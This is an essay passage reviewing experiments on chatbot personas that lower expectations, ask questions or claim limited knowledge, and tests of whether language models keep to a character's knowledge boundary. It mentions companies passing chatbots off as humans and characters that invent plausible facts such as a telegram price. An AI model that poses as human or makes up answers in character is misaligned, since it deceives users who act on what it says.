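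A second study with about 20 people per group added a middle schooler, a young student and a recent graduate, all of them warm. Intention to adopt was 4.42 for the toddler, 3.55 for the young student, 3.45 for the recent graduate and 3.35 for the trained professional. Khadpe and colleagues describe a steady decline as the promised competence rises, but most of it happens in one step. The toddler scored reliably higher than the student, the graduate and the professional, and no other pair differed reliably. Willingness to cooperate doesn't follow the same order. The toddler scored 4.50, the professional 3.87 and the middle schooler 3.52, the lowest average.

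Hardly anyone would give a working assistant the persona of a toddler. Eugene Goostman, at thirteen, would count as a middle schooler, and the railway museum's apprentice is probably closest to the recent graduate. The study found no clear advantage for characters like these over a trained professional.

In a third study, 80 new participants read one of the four original descriptions and rated how likely they were to try such a bot, without using it. Their answers reversed the result of the first study. The professional scored 3.35, the executive 2.55, the toddler 1.63 and the teenager 1.38. The low-competence descriptions had raised intention to adopt after use by 0.83 points, but they lowered willingness to try by 1.45 points. The questions were different, so the two figures can't simply be added up, but the gain after use depends on people trying the bot first.

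The paper also reports that competence and warmth together gave an extra boost to people's willingness to try the bot (*p* = 0.021). But the printed *F* of 1.54 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.22, so that boost may well be chance. The main effect of competence (*F* = 42.96) is not in doubt.

As a compromise, Khadpe and colleagues suggest attracting people with a competent description and lowering their expectations once the conversation starts, for instance by having the bot say it is still learning. They also propose a "professional trainee" who gradually becomes a professional. They tested neither idea in their experiments. The problem is less serious for an assistant that people don't choose. A visitor who wants to know when a botanical garden closes will use whatever assistant is on the website, though she might telephone instead if the character seems too incompetent.

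Khadpe and colleagues also had people rate the slogans of five well-known social chatbots, which mostly promised high competence. Microsoft presented Xiaoice as a sympathetic ear, and the bot kept its users in China. Tay, built on the same technology but advertised as having "zero chill", attracted trolls, and Microsoft withdrew it within 16 hours. The researchers rightly warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, since the two bots served different countries and differed in more than their slogans.

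### Language models with a false reputation

An experiment with real language models points the other way. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six models from OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families. A landing page introduced the model with a name, a release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page was accurate for a third of the participants, described a stronger model than the one they were using for another third, and described a weaker one for the rest. Everyone then worked with the model on three tasks: recreating a picture, writing a message to a prospective employer, and inventing funny phrases to fit sets of initials.

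Before the tasks, people whose model had been oversold rated its usefulness and ease of use at 4.21 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.96 for people whose model had been undersold. Their average ratings of its intelligence, on a scale of 1 to 7, were 5.46 and 4.79. After the tasks, the oversold group lowered its ratings and the undersold group raised them, but Morabito and colleagues report that the oversold group's ratings remained higher, as assimilation theory predicts.

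The design makes this result more impressive. Nobody can oversell the strongest model in a family or undersell the weakest, so the oversold group used weaker models on average, and the landing page outweighed that real difference in ability. The difference also means that *k* can't be found simply by comparing the two groups, because that calculation assumes equally good chatbots.

Morabito and colleagues also found that people's opinions rose when the model exceeded their expectations and fell when it disappointed them, while the quality of the finished work hardly predicted the change. Assimilation can produce this pattern as well as contrast can. In the example with *k* at 0.5, the user who expected a 2 moves up toward the truth, to 2.5, and the one who expected a 4 moves down toward it, to 3.5, but the user who expected more still gives the higher rating. A low promise leads to a better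 rating only if the user who expected less ends up rating the model higher, as happened with the toddler.

The size of the promise may explain why they crossed over in one experiment but not the other. The landing pages shifted expectations of usefulness and ease by only a quarter of a point, and an older language model could plausibly have done all three tasks. The mismatch is harder to miss when a toddler compares hotel packages. If contrast appears only when the gap is that obvious, it will do little for characters such as Walter, the botanical garden's night watchman, whom users would probably expect to know the opening hours.

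Assimilation would also cause a problem for Walter. He has accurate stories about ten plants, but a visitor who has heard that he only sees the beds by torchlight may trust those stories less too. A persona that explains the chatbot's gaps could therefore make visitors doubt its correct answers. None of these experiments measured whether people believed individual answers.

With a language model, expectations can also change the conversation. Scientific American describes an experiment in which 300 people discussed mental health with the same program. One group was told the program had no motives, another that it was trained to have empathy, and a third that it was manipulative and would be nice only to sell something. The results suggested that these beliefs affected what the program wrote. A person who expects empathy may confide more, giving the model more to respond to. Khadpe and colleagues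 found no such differences in the vocabulary of their conversations, but their participants had a fixed task and their hidden workers were instructed to stay neutral.

In six studies with 3,341 people, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) did find a contrast effect. AI that offered social support after difficult experiences exceeded people's expectations because they had expected it to have little capacity for feeling. Those low expectations came from knowing that the supporter was a machine, so a human persona might have raised them.

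### A name and a face raise the bar

The characters in this tactic are nearly always people, and giving a chatbot a human name and face raises customers' expectations. *Blame the Bot* (Crolic et al., 2022) compared "the Automated Customer Service Center" with "Jamie, the Customer Service Assistant", which had a face and wrote in the first person. In one experiment, people expected more help from Jamie (5.50 on a scale of 1 to 7) than from the automated centre (4.94). Afterwards they rated the two about equally (3.88 and 4.09), so both fell short of expectations, Jamie by more.

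Only angry customers held this against Jamie. The angry group had read a story about a broken camera, in which customer service kept them on hold and passed them from one person to another. They gave Jamie 2.09 stars out of 5 and the automated centre 2.58. People who read a calmer version gave Jamie slightly more stars than the centre, though the difference could be due to chance, and people who read a sad version clearly preferred Jamie. When the chatbot solved the problem, even angry people rated the company equally well with either version. So a human persona seems to do the most harm when an angry customer runs into a gap in the chatbot's knowledge, and a playful excuse would also be least welcome then.

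Crolic and colleagues also analysed 461,689 conversations with a phone company's chatbot, which had a woman's name, a cartoon portrait and a page about its likes and dislikes. Among customers who used angry words, those who addressed the chatbot by name were less satisfied. This is weaker evidence than the experiments, because people may start using a name in exasperation once a conversation is going badly. Only about 7.5 per cent of the conversations had a rating, although the researchers adjusted for this.

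The last experiment tested whether a modest introduction could undo the damage. All participants read an irritating story about trying to buy a camera. Half then read a warning that the bot would do its best but that some situations were too complex for it, "so please don't get your hopes too high". In the conversation, the bot gave vague product information and promised that someone would be in touch.

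| Rating of the company (1 to 7) | Automated centre | Jamie |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 4.63 | 3.90 |
| Warning | 4.25 | 4.32 |

The warning removed Jamie's disadvantage, which makes this the best evidence that lowering expectations can protect a human-like chatbot. It used no cover story, and the stated reason for expecting less was that Jamie was "just a bot". But the warning did not raise ratings overall. Jamie's rating rose by 0.42 and the automated centre's fell by 0.38, so a nameless chatbot may gain nothing from such a warning.

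People's ratings of the bot's own performance hardly changed either. The warning cut expectations from 4.93 to 3.78, but final ratings were about 3.94 without it and 4.02 with it, judging from the published differences between expectations and final ratings. That puts *k* at about −0.07. By contrast, a drop of only 0.69 in expectations had raised the travel bot's ratings by 0.44. Unlike this bot, the travel bot did its job well. Low expectations may add to the credit for a good performance without making up for a poor one, though the two experiments differed in many other ways.

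Preventing surprise does not necessarily please users, either. *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search* (2025) reports that when AI search tools explained their workings to users, the mismatch between expectation and experience became steadier, but satisfaction fell.

Grimes, Schuetzler and Giboney (2021) observe in *Mental models and expectation violations in conversational AI interactions* that some companies try to pass a chatbot off as a human, which is further than Jamie's makers went. Morabito and colleagues cite their work as evidence that the way a system is presented changes how people see it, whatever it can do. A chatbot presented as a human has to meet the expectations people have of an employee. If "Marjorie from the front desk" says that this is her first week, the excuse has to lower expectations further than would be necessary for a nameless search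 box.

### Experts who give generic replies

Labelling a chatbot as an expert can cause a similar problem. *When a Chatbot Disappoints You* describes an experiment on emotional support in which a chatbot was labelled as an expert or a non-expert and gave replies that were either generic or responsive to what the user had said. Users thought better of the chatbot when its replies were responsive. *The Adaptation Paradox* (2025), summarising several such studies, says that people form a negative impression when a chatbot labelled as an expert gives generic feedback.

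That result is awkward for the DOCTOR script, which uses remarks like "Please go on". A psychiatrist may get away with such remarks, but few other experts could. For example, visitors would have no reason to admire the garden's head gardener for making them.

Lew and Walther (2023) varied how closely replies in an online shop's chat followed from what the customer had said, how quickly they came, and whether the customer thought a human or a chatbot was writing. Fast replies that followed closely from the customer's words were the most credible, whoever had supposedly written them. Believing that a human was writing didn't lead customers to excuse answers that missed the point, so giving a chatbot a human persona probably won't either.

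This predicts trouble for some in-character replies but not others. SGT Star's "Uh, next question" ignores what the person asked. When Walter says he only sees the blue poppy by torchlight and that there is a list at the entrance, he is at least talking about the poppy. A language model can usually respond to the wording of a question even when it has no answer, so it should be able to avoid the generic excuses that older characters relied on.

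### Likeable mistakes

An ignorant character might also appeal to people because they find its failings endearing. In what psychologists call the pratfall effect, a capable person becomes more likeable after a small blunder, such as spilling a drink. The person has to seem capable already, and the blunder shouldn't inconvenience the onlooker. A coverage gap often meets neither condition, because the user leaves without the answer and, if the gap comes early in the conversation, the chatbot has not yet shown that it is good at anything.

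*Beyond Words* (2025) describes a chatbot that imitated human imperfections by hesitating and correcting itself as it typed. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 generated its replies. The imperfections had less influence than the researchers had hoped, because participants paid more attention to the content of the replies, some of which had little to do with what the participants had written. The researchers also think that when people realise they are talking to a machine, they stop judging whether it seems natural and start judging whether it is useful, quick and accurate. They offered this as an explanation for a messy result and did not test it separately.

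If they are right, human faults help a chatbot most while users still believe it is human, as contest judges sometimes did. The Danish students knew the joking Alexa speaker was a machine, and its self-mockery made it seem less intelligent to them. Visitors who know Walter is a chatbot may enjoy hearing that he used to be a baker, but they will still expect him to tell them correctly when the gates close.

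## Experiments on chatbots that ask questions, learn or need help

A character who knows little also has a reason to ask questions. Asking questions lets a chatbot lead the conversation, as DOCTOR and the German museum guide Max did, and keeps users near the topics its makers have prepared. Questions may also make users like the speaker more, and people may be more forgiving of speakers they like. Most of the evidence on liking comes from conversations between people.

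### Nine questions in fifteen minutes

In the first experiment of *It Doesn't Hurt to Ask* (Huang, Yeomans and colleagues, 2017), 199 pairs of strangers got to know each other by instant message for 15 minutes. The researchers privately told one person in each pair to ask either at least nine questions or at most four. Those told to ask more asked about ten on average, and the others about four. Their partners, who didn't know about the instruction, rated their liking for the frequent questioners at 5.79 out of 7 and for the others at 5.31.

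This effect is modest. If you picked one partner at random from each group, the one with the frequent questioner would have given the higher rating about 60 per cent of the time. In another experiment, with 169 pairs and instructions for both partners, the average ratings were 6.02 and 5.79. The questioners didn't expect their questions to make any difference.

Huang and colleagues then showed the transcripts of the second experiment to 612 other people, who liked the frequent questioners no better than the rest. These readers preferred people who had answered a lot of questions. SGT Blackwell's and SGT Star's raters hadn't taken part in the conversations either, so if a sergeant's question made the person he was talking to like him more, the raters could easily have missed it.

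The kind of question seems to matter too. A follow-up question asks for more about what the partner has said, while a full-switch question starts an unrelated topic. People who asked more follow-up questions were better liked. Full-switch questions had no clear connection with liking, but coders judged people who asked a lot of them to be less responsive. The researchers hadn't told anyone which kind to ask, so the link with liking may exist only because likeable people ask more follow-up questions.

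They found a similar pattern among 110 speed daters. Daters whose follow-up rate was eight percentage points higher got about one more offer of a second date in an evening of 20 dates. The pattern disappeared when they compared each person's dates with one another, so asking more on a particular date didn't seem to help. Kluger and Malloy (2019), in *Question Asking as a Dyadic Behavior*, reanalysed these data and concluded that asking more tended to go with fewer offers, at least for men. Yeomans, Brooks and colleagues (2019), in *It helps to ask*, replied that the critics had tested the wrong variables. The dispute is only about the speed dating, which is the weakest evidence because nobody controlled how many questions the daters asked. *Correction to "It doesn't hurt to ask"* (2025) reports that an independent audit of the whole paper found minor errors that didn't change its conclusions.

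### Following the user or steering the conversation

A follow-up question stays on the user's topic, which the chatbot may know nothing about. If a visitor to the botanical garden's website mentions her tomatoes, "What are you growing them in?" shows interest but invites a conversation about tomatoes. "Have you seen our glasshouses?" brings her back to something the chatbot can discuss, but it is a full-switch question. DOCTOR mostly avoided this conflict because, unlike a garden's chatbot, it had no subject beyond the patient's own life, so it could ask about almost anything the patient mentioned.

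*Emora* (Finch, Finch and colleagues, 2020) describes a social chatbot from Emory University whose makers found a partial way round the problem. They prepared conversations about twenty popular video games. When a user's favourite is some other game, Emora says it would like to learn about it and asks for its genre and game mode. These questions follow up on what the user said but suit any game, so the makers could write them in advance. The railway museum's apprentice could likewise respond to a journey she has never heard of by asking whether the train was steam or diesel.

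Finch and colleagues entered Emora in Amazon's Alexa Prize, a competition in which members of the public chat with university teams' programs and rate them from 1 to 5. Emora averaged 3.61 over the last seven days of the semifinals. Finch and colleagues didn't report how users rated the conversations about unfamiliar games.

For three days in April 2020, the team gave half of Emora's users an opening that offered facts about the coronavirus, such as local case numbers and death rates. The other half got an opening about how the pandemic was affecting them, which began by asking whether their life had changed much. Average ratings were 3.59 for the facts and 3.73 for the personal opening, a difference that met only a lenient standard of statistical significance (*p* < 0.10). Users may have liked being asked about themselves, or they may have disliked hearing about death rates.

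Conversations that touched on the user's home, work or family had an average rating of 3.85, compared with 3.79 for conversations about films, music, sports or virtual reality. Users weren't randomly assigned to these topics, and people who were enjoying themselves may have been more willing to talk about their families. Even taken at face value, the Emora figures suggest that a personal, inquisitive style raises ratings by only about a tenth of a point.

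### The curious robot and the questions it got back

Asking questions can also lead people to ask the chatbot more questions. In *Expression of Curiosity in Social Robots*, Ceha, Chhibber and colleagues (2019) had 30 university students play a rock-classification game with a small humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. For some students, the robot made statements, such as "My rock is metamorphic". For others, it phrased much the same information as questions. For a third group, it asked questions and also explained its curiosity, for example by saying that it had never seen shiny rocks before. The researchers discarded one student's data.

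| Average per student | Statements | Questions | Questions with a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| How curious the robot seemed (1 to 7) | 3.78 | 5.89 | 5.90 |
| Questions the student asked about the task | 1.00 | 8.89 | 3.20 |

Students who played with the questioning robot asked it roughly nine times as many questions about the task as those who heard only statements. This is good for teaching, but it should worry the designer of a limited-domain assistant, because every question from a user is another chance to reach a coverage gap. The Wilcoxes had to prepare their cat chatbot, Angela, for the same problem. Ceha and colleagues' students mostly kept to the subject of rocks. If one strayed, the operator had the robot refuse plainly by saying that it didn't know about anything else.

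Explaining the robot's curiosity didn't make it seem more curious, and students who got an explanation asked fewer questions than those who didn't. Each group had only nine or ten people, and individuals differed widely, so the results can't show that giving a reason discourages people. But they also don't support the idea that a character's questions work better with a backstory.

The three versions of the robot didn't differ measurably in likeability, perceived intelligence or how much students learned with them. A group of 29 was probably too small to reveal an effect on liking as small as the one Huang and colleagues found.

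A robot that runs on a language model can ask more varied questions. In *Investigating LLM-Driven Curiosity in Human-Robot Interaction*, Leusmann, Belardinelli and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to control a two-armed robot that helped 20 people make pizzas or cocktails. In its curious version, the robot shook containers to find out what they held and asked people which toppings they usually liked. People found this version more human-like, preferred it and spent longer with it. The extra time is welcome when two partners are making a pizza, but it would not be welcome to a visitor checking a library's opening hours.

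### Vincent, who forgot to pay for his server

A character can ask for help as well as information. In *Caring for Vincent*, Lee, Ackermans and colleagues (2019) built a chatbot called Vincent that talked to 67 people on Facebook Messenger every day for two weeks. For half of them, Vincent was a helper who led them through exercises in being kind to themselves. He told the rest that he had arrived late at an IP address, failed a programming course and forgotten to pay his server fee, and he asked them what he should do.

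Vincent never claimed to be human. His writers adapted ordinary human mishaps to a machine's life, and none of the participants questioned whether a chatbot could have bills to pay. So a character can have a reason to need help without being human, and a designer who dislikes using a fictional apprentice could give a museum's chatbot the troubles of a newly installed program.

The researchers measured self-compassion, meaning how kindly people treat themselves over their own failings, on a scale of 1 to 5. They excluded three people who had barely taken part. The average rose from 3.14 to 3.26 among people who looked after Vincent (*p* = 0.029) and from 3.14 to 3.18 among people he looked after (*p* = 0.286). Lee and colleagues concluded that the needy Vincent was more effective. *PlantWhisperer* (2026) repeats this conclusion, and *Self-Care and Mental Health* (2026) uses him as its typical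 example of technology that provides social care.

The experiment doesn't establish that the needy Vincent worked better. His advantage was less than a tenth of a point, and the direct comparison between the groups gave a p-value of 0.449. One group's change can be statistically significant when another's is not, without any reliable difference between the groups. The researchers also used a one-sided test, which counts only a rise as evidence. A two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.058 for even the significant result. Every participant talked to some version of Vincent, so the rise might have happened without him.

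The more important result for a cover story is that people rated the two Vincents about equally for likeability and intelligence, although one kept confessing to blunders. Those blunders were part of Vincent's story and didn't get in the user's way, whereas the self-mocking Alexa speaker, which was rated less intelligent, was joking about a request it had just failed to hear. This could explain why the results differed, but 64 people are too few to rule out a modest drop in Vincent's ratings. When Vincent asked one participant whether he was the dumbest bot they had ever seen, the participant said no, but added that people expect a bot to be cleverly programmed and know everything.

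### Pupils made of software

In some educational software, the program's ignorance needs no explanation because the user's job is to teach it. People who teach a subject often learn it better than people who only study it. Researchers call this the protégé effect, and a program can play the pupil. *Curiosity Notebook* (Lee, Chauhan and colleagues, 2021) describes two earlier examples. In one, children teach a character called Betty by drawing a map of causes and effects, such as the link between burning fossil fuels and carbon dioxide, and then quiz her on it. In the other, a program called SimStudent attempts algebra problems while the learner corrects it. Learners who taught SimStudent got better at carrying out procedures but didn't understand the concepts any better.

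*Using Conversational Agents To Support Learning By Teaching* (2019) describes Curiosity Notebook, the researchers' own platform, where people teach an agent how to classify things such as rocks. The agent asks questions and reveals what it hasn't understood. Twelve primary-school pupils taught a robot over four weeks, and 41 university students taught a chatbot online for an hour. The researchers used these studies to observe how people teach and to improve the platform, so the studies don't show how much the agent's ignorance contributed.

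The platform's makers also avoided coverage gaps by limiting what people could say. According to *Natural Language Communication with a Teachable Agent* (2022), people originally taught the agent by selecting sentences from articles on the screen, and typed only short replies to questions such as what kind of rock granite is, so they couldn't ask about unrelated subjects. The 2022 project replaced this with free conversation. *Chrysalis* (2025) cites later evidence that teaching in ordinary language works better than selecting sentences, although selecting is faster.

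Researchers now give language models the role of pupil. In *Empowering Vocabulary Learning Through Teaching AI* (2026), for example, the learner teaches the model words. *Chrysalis* cites evidence that people learn more when they teach a model this way. But the model usually knows the lesson already. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that if the model playing the novice stays too competent, learners may stop explaining and checking and simply accept its answers. Betty really didn't know the material, so she had no answers for children to copy until they had taught her some.

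A child who explains photosynthesis to Betty benefits from explaining it, even if Betty never gets it right. This protégé effect is of little use to a library or garden, where visitors need the chatbot to explain things to them, such as ticket prices.

### Whether the answer goes anywhere

A system really needs an answer if the answer changes something it does later. One way to check is to delete the user's reply and see whether the system would have behaved differently. Several of these characters were presented as curious, but by this test the systems didn't need the answers.

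| What the user supplies | What becomes of it |
|---|---|
| Advice for Vincent | He continues with the same script whatever the user types |
| An explanation of holes in rocks | The curious robot's operator already has the facts, from a video the student has also seen |
| A child's age, for Hans Christian Andersen | It affects the wording of his next question and little else |
| What the user did today, in Emora's first version | Emora gives a stock reply and picks the next topic at random, but its makers study the answers |
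| The fact that the user is a student | Emora stores it and returns to it later in the conversation |
| A map of causes and effects, for Betty | Betty uses it to answer quiz questions |

The first version of Emora's question about the user's day was unusual because the team really needed the answers. They collected answers for a month, ranked them by frequency, and then wrote replies for the most common ones, such as work, school and chores. But a user who had just described a bad day at work saw no sign of this, and users can respond only to the use they see. A stored answer that never comes up again will probably earn no goodwill, while a chatbot that says "I remember you saying" could earn some even if it does nothing else with the information. Whether it is honest to pretend interest is a separate question.

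The studies of Vincent, Emora and the curious robot did not compare a version of the character that used people's answers with one that ignored them. Leusmann and colleagues mention an earlier experiment that came close, in which people found a robot more engaging when it showed that it was learning from their answers. *Curiosity Notebook* cites a related result from education, in which people learned more if they also watched their pupil use what they had taught it than if they only taught.

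Yeomans and Wood Brooks (2025), in *Boomerasking*, studied people who ask a question, ignore the reply, and then answer the question themselves, as in "How was your weekend?" followed by "Mine was amazing!" These people think they make a good impression, but others find them insincere and prefer someone who talks about themselves without asking first. The animated Andersen came close to this when he asked a child's age and then told a story about himself at that age. If people judge chatbots the same way, the museum apprentice would do better to tell her own railway story than to ask for the visitor's and ignore it.

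The apprentice would suit the missing experiment. She would ask every visitor the same question about their last train journey. She would ignore the answer in one group, mention it later in a second, and use it to choose which locomotive to recommend in a third. Comparing the last two groups would show whether people care that their answer is used or whether a mention is enough.

### When a visitor only wants the answer

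Repeating a question can spoil its effect. After each successful turn, Ceha and colleagues' robot asked about the type, name or features of the student's rock, and one student said the repeated questions made it "more robotic". The more often the robot had asked about the type of a particular rock, the less likely the student was to request a fun fact about that rock a week later. Someone who used the helper version of Vincent compared the chatbot to a friend who asks how you are out of courtesy and doesn't listen to the answer. Huang and colleagues suspect that too many questions would annoy people even in a friendly chat, especially if the person asking reveals little in return. The frequent questioners in their study asked only about ten questions in 15 minutes, so the study doesn't show how many would be too many.

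People using an information service may reach that limit sooner. Huang and colleagues' participants were told to get to know each other, Emora's users had asked their speaker for a chat, and Vincent's users were taking part in a paid study; none of them was waiting for information. The closest experiment to an information request is *Human Perceptions of a Curious Robot*, in which Walker, Weatherwax and colleagues showed people videos of a robot that a user had sent to check what was in a box. When the robot left its task to investigate something else, people saw this as curiosity and thought the robot less competent. An explanation from the robot only partly restored their view of its competence.

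A visitor who types "When do you close?" and is asked about her favourite flower has much the same complaint as someone whose robot wanders off, although the situations differ. The safest question for an information assistant is therefore one whose answer it needs to help the visitor. If she wants to know the way to the palms, the chatbot's persona, Walter, the garden's night watchman, can ask which gate she came in by. He has a natural reason to ask because he can't see her, and the chatbot needs the answer to choose the right directions. His reply will show that the chatbot used her answer. If she asks when the garden closes, he should just tell her.

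## Tests of whether language models can keep to a character's limited knowledge

DOCTOR's largest dictionary held about fifty keywords, and its persona made this look like tact. A museum that builds a character on a large language model has the opposite problem, because the model's training text covers far more than any apprentice or night watchman would know. If the botanical garden ran Walter on such a model, he could give the blue poppy's Latin name and explain how to grow it, though his cover story says he only sees it by torchlight. Since the software no longer sets the limit, the operator has to choose a knowledge boundary, the line between what the character should and should not know, and get the model to keep to it.

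An operator may want the boundary for the sake of the fiction, or because nobody at the garden has checked the model's advice on poppies and the garden doesn't want to be responsible for it. The model also has real gaps, since it has no information on whether the poppy is in bloom this week unless someone provides it. The character may reveal information it is supposed to lack, or make something up when the model itself lacks the information. Researchers often call both "character hallucination", which is a confusing name for the first because the revealed information is usually true.

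### A clerk from 1914 is asked about Python

In *Character-LLM*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) asked models playing Beethoven how to write Python code for a quick sort, a standard way to sort a list. Suppose a visitor to a postal museum asks its chatbot, which plays a 1914 telegraph clerk named Agnes, whether she can write Python. There are four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Agnes's reply | What the visitor now has |
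|---|---|---|
| Correct in-character reply | "The only python I know of is the snake. I can write Morse, if that's any use." | No answer, and she knows it |
| Leak of knowledge | "Yes. To show a greeting on the screen, you type print("Hello")." | A correct answer from the wrong person |
| Invented fact | "We learned Python at training school. It's the code for naval telegrams." | A false belief about telegraphy |
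| Break in character | "I'm an AI playing a clerk from 1914, and I only cover the telegraph." | No answer, and the real reason |

Some replies deny knowledge the character shouldn't have but still reveal it. When ChatGPT played Beethoven, it said it had never heard of Python, then compared arranging notes with arranging "the elements in a sorting algorithm".

In a detective game, a leak would be the worst outcome because it gives away the ending. In the Turing tests, the 19-year-old persona would have lost by breaking character. For an assistant, the worst outcome is invention. After any of the other replies, the visitor either has a correct answer or knows that she needs to ask someone else. An invention leaves her with a wrong answer, and the persona hides the error because she has no reason to doubt what a telegraph clerk says, especially about telegrams.

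Few visitors would believe in the naval code. But suppose one asks what a telegram to Leeds cost, the museum's files don't include the price, and Agnes says ninepence, which sounds just like a correct answer. The formula for visible failures, *P* = *g* × *e* × *u*, counts only ignorance that looks wrong for the speaker, so the made-up price would count as a success. A museum could bring *P* close to zero by letting Agnes make up whatever she doesn't know, so it needs to count false statements separately.

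### Telling the model what the character doesn't know

The easiest method is to describe the limits of the character's knowledge in the prompt, the text that a model receives along with the user's message. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this in *TimeChara* with 14 characters from four series of novels, each fixed at one moment in the story. The researchers named the moment in the prompt and instructed the model not to mention anything that happened later. They wrote 10,895 questions with the help of GPT-4 and used 600 of them for their main comparison. One example is asking Harry Potter, in his first year at school, who his wife is. Another model judged the replies using notes on what the character had experienced.

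When asked about events after the point where the character's knowledge ends, GPT-4o stayed within that knowledge only 46 per cent of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so 29 per cent of the time. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to think step by step, showing it examples or having it revise its own replies raised its score by two points at most.

Models can fail in this way even when they can correctly identify the limits of a character's knowledge. *CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with 40 characters from five cultural regions. In one set of questions, the models had to say whether the character knew of something from a later period or another fictional world, and the right answer was no. In another set, they had to choose a fact about the same thing from five options, one of which was to decline.

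| Model | Said the character wouldn't know | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 45.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0% | 64.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 37.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 87.8% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 59.5% |

When a model recognised the boundary of its character's knowledge but picked the correct fact anyway, Han and colleagues checked whether it had guessed. They asked about the same person again, with the model now playing that person. For five of the six models, 78 to 100 per cent of these cases reflected real knowledge.

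Multiple choice probably exaggerates the problem, because it lists the forbidden answer as an option. In a conversation, Agnes would have to bring up the programming language herself. Questions about modern inventions also caused fewer of these lapses than questions about people from other worlds.

Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, used open conversation and newer models. Here the secret was in the prompt and not in the model's training. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse, and a companion asks a character who speaks no Spanish what they said. Each of the 480 scenes had a twin that differed only in the object and the place. Zhang scored each reply as

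$$D = I(\text{target}) - I(\text{foil})$$

where the first term is 1 if the reply names the object or place from its own scene and the second is 1 if it names one from the twin. A lucky guess is as likely to match one as the other, so guesses cancel out on average. What remains is the share of replies that used the secret.

In most replies, eleven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, used the content of speech their character couldn't understand or hear. The average was 67 points for speech in a language the character didn't know and 72 for speech the character couldn't hear. One character said, "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though."

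The leading companies' models did much better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 scored 1 point or less for leakage, and still used almost all the facts their characters were allowed to know. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 26 when the prompt only listed the character's languages, but 3 when Zhang let it reason for longer. So an instruction in the prompt can work with a good current model, which the 2024 results would not have suggested.

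A model that leaks little under one wording may leak much more under another. In one version of the test, the open-weight model Gemma-4-31B leaked nothing, but when Zhang rearranged the scene description and left the boundary unchanged, its leak rose to 62 points. Combining such changes raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's leak from 0 to 21 points and Sonnet's from 0.5 to 13, while the other four company models stayed at 1 or below. The postal museum therefore can't rely on a published score and should test Agnes again whenever someone edits her prompt.

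### Keeping facts out of the prompt

Zhang's most reliable remedy was to remove the secret before the model saw it. The program replaced each hidden event with only what the character could have noticed, such as Alex appearing to put something away. For the open-weight models, the average leak fell from 61 points to zero, and the characters used permitted facts as often as before.

Asking the models to do this filtering themselves worked less well, because they also removed facts the character should have known. For example, Qwen3.8-27B reported only that Casey had said something in Japanese, even when the character spoke Japanese.

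This is a good reason for a museum to keep staff rotas and unannounced exhibitions out of Agnes's prompt. But the method works only for information the operator supplies, so it can't remove knowledge the model gained in training, such as how to write Python.

### Documents and a separate check

Many assistants use retrieval. The program searches a collection of approved documents for passages related to the question and adds the best matches to the prompt, with an instruction to answer from them. If the character is fixed at one point in time, the program can also leave out later documents.

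Another method checks what the character could know before the model replies. In Ahn and colleagues' version, the model first works out which book and chapter a question refers to and whether that comes after the character's current point in the story. If it does, the program adds a warning not to answer. Otherwise, the model works out whether the character was present, and if not, the program adds a different warning. The model then replies in character. GPT-4o's scores show that the two methods solve different problems.

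| Share of replies that fit the character's knowledge | Prompt only | Retrieval from the character's past | Separate check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later events | 46.0% | 51.0% | 94.5% | 95.5% |
| Past events the character missed | 74.0% | 74.0% | 84.0% | 89.0% |
| Past events the character saw | 90.0% | 92.0% | 83.0% | 86.0% |
| Other facts about the past | 65.5% | 74.5% | 68.5% | 79.5% |

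Retrieval helped most with facts the character should have known. It did little to keep later events out, because the model could still draw on what it had learned from the books. The check more than doubled the score for later events, but it also wrongly flagged some scenes the character had seen. Its success also depends on how well the model can place an event in the story's timeline. When GPT-3.5 did the checking, the score for later events reached only 47.5 per cent.

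The judging model gave characters slightly lower marks for personality when they used the check (6.02 out of 7, down from 6.26). According to Ahn and colleagues, it seemed to score replies higher when they gave information away. A museum that uses one model to grade another's performance as Agnes could therefore give higher marks to replies that reveal things Agnes shouldn't know.

A yes-or-no check also gives every clerk in 1914 the same knowledge. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) proposes a supervising model that estimates how likely a person with a given background is to know a fact, and lets the character use the fact with that probability. If three clerks in ten had heard of a certain inventor, Agnes would have a 30 per cent chance of having heard of him. The chatbot would then need to store the result, or her answer could change later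 the same day.

#### When the documents have no answer

The telegram to Leeds is a harder case for retrieval, because a search tool normally returns the closest passages it has, even if they are irrelevant. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested models on questions that their search tool could not answer. Every model often answered anyway, and 65 per cent of those wrong answers copied words from an irrelevant passage.

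The researchers then had the tool refuse. Three models (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5) had declined to answer 24 per cent of the time. An instruction in the prompt raised this to 32 per cent, and a refusal from the tool raised it to 84 per cent, while wrong answers fell from 65 to 11 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 instead declined less often with the tool's refusal (3 per cent) than with the instruction (17 per cent).

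None of these models was playing a character, but the same lesson applies to Agnes. If the museum's search finds no price for Leeds, it should return a message saying so, not a page about telegram boys' bicycles. The prompt should also say that no price was found, because models differ in whether they follow the search result or the prompt.

A character can also refuse questions it should answer. *Staying In Character* (2026) therefore tests for both errors, with 2,442 questions that a character from one of eight novels should be able to answer and 1,944 that it should decline. A character that always claimed ignorance would get full marks on the second set but fail the first.

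### Training on examples of not knowing

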